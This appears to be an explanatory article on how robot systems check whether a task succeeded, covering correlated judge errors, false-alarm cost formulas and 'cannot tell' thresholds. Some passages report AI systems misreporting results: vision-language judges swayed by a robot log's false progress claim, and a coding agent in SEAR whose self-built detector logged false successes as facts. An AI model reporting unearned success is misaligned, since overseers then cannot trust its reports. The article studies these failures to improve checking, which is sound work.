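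Two checks can make the same mistake even with different cameras if one sees the other's verdict. Li and colleagues cite a study that showed judges clips of a robot losing progress, with a line of text added from the robot's log. When the line was a false report of progress, the judges switched from a right verdict to a wrong one 10 to 35 percentage points more often than after a neutral line. This happened with Gemini, Qwen and GPT models, and a one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. A second check should therefore not receive the first one's verdict, or should at least receive it with such a warning.

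A check can also contain the same mistake as the program it checks. If one language model writes both the robot's program and the test for success, it may misread the instruction the same way both times. Li and colleagues describe a system, PyRUA-DataFarm, in which one role writes the success test, which then can't change, before another role writes the program that controls the robot. An independent reviewer also examines every recorded attempt before it enters the training data.

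One can measure how much two checks' errors overlap by running both on the same labelled failures and counting how many both accept. If each accepts 20 out of 100 failures, independent checks would both accept about four. If both accept the same 15, the second check adds little, even though its error rate equals the first's.

A check that can end attempts can do great damage if nobody compares its verdicts with the true outcomes. In SEAR, a benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, coding agents practise on simulated robot tasks. One agent had to build its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 episodes. The detector then reported success on 699 later attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Each wrong report ended the attempt, and the agent stored the false success in memory as a fact. The agent scored 4.6% on the benchmark, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the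 same set-up. A person who looked at ten of the reported successes would probably have found that about nine were failures.

### The price of checking

Waiting reduces the number of tasks a robot can do in an hour. A robot that needs 10 seconds per task does 360 tasks an hour, but only 300 if it also waits two seconds after each one.

A complete procedure might take one second for the withdrawal, two for the wait and three for a physical test, making the cycle 16 seconds long and allowing 225 tasks an hour. If the robot runs the physical test on only a fifth of its attempts, the average cycle falls to 13.6 seconds and it does about 265 tasks an hour. This is another reason to run the test only when the pictures leave doubt. A fixed camera can also watch the cup while the arm starts another task nearby, although the arm may then block the view or knock the cup over.

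False alarms also increase with each added check. Two independent checks that each reject 5% of real successes together reject 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Six such checks would reject 26.5% of good placements, each leading to an unnecessary retry. This is a reason not to turn every step into a separate verdict. Withdrawing and waiting, for example, can instead improve the pictures used for a single verdict.

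Strict wording can make a judge miss as many real successes as requiring several checks does. In a test that Li and colleagues cite, a video judge with a generic instruction reported success on 26.1% of the clips that showed no success. After its developers optimised the instruction using three demonstrations, the judge made no such errors on the same clips, but it recognised only 68.8% of the real successes.

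A check that runs during a movement can also make an attempt fail when it would have succeeded. In CoffeeSetupMug, one of the simulated tasks on which Wang and colleagues developed UniCraft, a robot has to put a mug under the spout of a coffee machine. Suppose someone adds a grip check that stops the arm when the finger opening changes by more than 2 mm. When the mug touches the machine's base, it shifts slightly between the fingers, so the check reports a lost grip and stops the arm just before the mug is in place. Allowing more movement once the mug touches the machine, or running the check only while the arm is carrying the mug, may fix this.

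A new check needs to be tested on attempts that succeeded without it. UniCraft does this for every change to its programs, and keeps a change made to raise the success rate only if at least one tested case improves and none gets worse. With GPT-6 Astra as the model, 12 of 31 proposed changes passed.

This rule doesn't prevent all regressions, because it covers only the cases tested. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the success rate on one group of unfamiliar kitchen tasks fell from 23.75% after the first round of learning to 17.5% after the second, then rose to 21.25%. The changes affected grasping, movement planning and perception as well as checks, so the drop can't be traced to any one of them.

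### How many false alarms are affordable?

The limit of 2% to 3% false alarms that Li and colleagues cite for a perfect monitor comes from *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a study of monitors that watch a simulated robot during an attempt and can stop it early. After an alarm, the robot resets the scene and starts again. The researchers saved the simulation's state many times during each attempt, then restarted it from these saved states more than 128,000 times in all to find out what would have happened with and without an intervention.

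The study expressed all costs in resets and assumed that a successful attempt of typical length costs 0.1 resets in running time. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, failed in 13.7% of attempts, and each failure ran until the time limit and cost 0.227 resets. A monitor that stopped every failure immediately would save 3.1 resets in 100 attempts. A false alarm costs about 1.3 resets: one for the reset itself and 0.297 for completing the task afresh. The savings would therefore offset 2.4 false alarms among the 86 successful attempts, a false-alarm rate of 2.8%.

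As a formula, if a share *p* of attempts fails, each caught failure saves *S* and each false alarm costs *R*, a perfect monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

*f* = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*S* / *R*).

If the false alarms come early in the attempt, each wastes less running time and the limit rises to 3.3%. The limit was 2.0% to 2.4% for the second policy, π0.5, which failed less often.

Real monitors have less room for false alarms because they miss some failures and detect others late. One monitor raised an alarm when the gripper had hardly moved for some time. It caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220, so acting on its alarms would have helped only if its false-alarm rate had been below 1.0%. The actual rate was 7.25%, and acting on the alarms raised the average effort per completed task from about 0.30 resets to 0.38.

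None of the four types of monitor was shown to be better than leaving the two policies alone, even though most scored well on the usual detection measures. When the researchers deliberately made OpenVLA-OFT worse, so that it failed in about a third of attempts, one monitor saved a little in some of the evaluations. This agrees with the formula, in which *f* rises with *p*.

The 2% to 3% limit doesn't apply directly to completion checks. In this study, the simulator reveals every failure by the time limit, so an alarm only saves time. A failure that a completion check misses may go unnoticed until the robot carries an empty plate to the sink, so *S* is much larger. If the benefit of catching a failure equals the harm of a false alarm, the limit for a perfect check is *p*/(1 − *p*), or 15.9% with the same policy. For a judge that catches 76% of failures, as Guardian did, the limit is 12%, and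 Guardian rejected 9% of real successes. The 2% to 3% limit is relevant when a check stops attempts that would soon have visibly failed anyway.

The study also leaves out the damage a real robot might cause, since all its failures were simulated attempts that ran out of time. The researchers assumed the costs rather than measuring them, but when they tried other costs for running time, the monitor that watched for movement still cost more than no monitor.

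Trials on real robots have been too small to show whether a monitor stays within such limits. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 trials in which a robot packed reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of these. No false alarm triggered a recovery, but the true rate of such false alarms could still be as high as about 7%. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that reads a policy's internal signals caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task. It raised one false alarm in eight successes (12.5%), but the true rate could be below 1% or above 50%. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 3% would take about 100 successful attempts without a false alarm.

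### When the check cannot tell

If the cup is hidden in every picture, neither "success" nor "failure" is justified. A check should therefore have a third answer, "cannot tell", that triggers an action that can settle the question. Without this answer, some logged verdicts will be guesses, and a user of the log can't distinguish them from the well-founded ones.

For a judge that gives a probability of success *p*, the third answer corresponds to a middle range. Suppose a false success costs *F*, an unnecessary retry costs *A*, and a closer look that settles the question costs *Q*. It is cheaper to accept the result without a closer look if (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *Q*, and cheaper to retry if *p* × *A* is less than *Q*. The check should therefore

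- accept if *p* is above 1 − *Q*/*F*,
- reject if *p* is below *Q*/*A*, and
- otherwise answer "cannot tell".

If a false success wastes 60 seconds of work, an unnecessary retry wastes 10 seconds and a closer look takes 3 seconds, the check accepts when the estimated probability of success is above 0.95 and rejects when it is below 0.3. Between those thresholds, the robot takes a closer look. This middle range widens as a false success does more damage.

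These thresholds work only if the probabilities are accurate. On unfamiliar robots, RoboJev's probabilities were off by 0.15 on average, so a threshold of 0.95 could admit many more failures than intended. A judge may also give a high probability to something it can't see, so the check should return "cannot tell" whenever no picture shows the place where the cup meets the plate, whatever the probability.

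What the robot should do next depends on why the check can't tell:

- If something blocks the view or the distance is unclear, the robot should move the gripper or the camera and look again.
- If the view is clear but a good and a bad result look alike, it should run a physical test.
- If neither is possible, or the test could cause damage, it should ask a person.

If the peg looks seated but has a 16% chance of being loose, taking more pictures only wastes time, so the robot should go straight to the pull test.

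The closest test of this approach is Li and colleagues' Fly-by-Code, a system for simulated flying robots. When the available feedback can't show whether an attempt succeeded, a language model writes a diagnostic program that moves the camera to see the result or interacts with the scene to test a suspected cause. In 60 trials over six tasks, false reports of completion fell from 25 to 5. The success rate was 75%, compared with 31.7% when the model received only text output and 48.3% when it also received a record of what its program had done. The diagnostic programs also helped the model repair its mistakes, so the rise in the success rate doesn't measure the benefit of better checks alone. The results also come from simulation, where moving a camera is easy and a failed probe breaks nothing.

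A gentle response to an alarm is often better than starting again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the reset with a short fixed routine. The arm paused, released any object it was holding and drew back, and then the policy continued. This cut the extra penalty for acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, although the monitors still weren't shown to be better than no monitor. The routine can also do harm. With one weakened policy, 50 of 51 failed attempts contained a moment from which the policy could still have succeeded at least half the time by continuing. When the routine was used, only 43 contained such a moment.

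Asking a person works only if that person can see more than the check did. In Chen's sample of 200 robot videos, a person marked almost a third as unclear, so sending such a video to someone else would often produce another "cannot tell". The person needs to look at the real scene or control the camera. If a robot asks for help on 10% of 1,000 attempts and each answer takes 30 seconds, the person spends 50 minutes answering. Without a limit on repeated looks, the robot could circle the same cup indefinitely, so it needs a limit after which it asks a person or records the attempt as unresolved.

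Unresolved attempts shouldn't enter the training data as good examples, but leaving them out means the data contain fewer placements in which the gripper or a container hides the result. Researchers can publish the success rate as a range. If 120 of 200 attempts succeeded, 50 failed and 30 remained unresolved, the true success rate lies between 60%, if all the unresolved attempts failed, and 75%, if they all succeeded.
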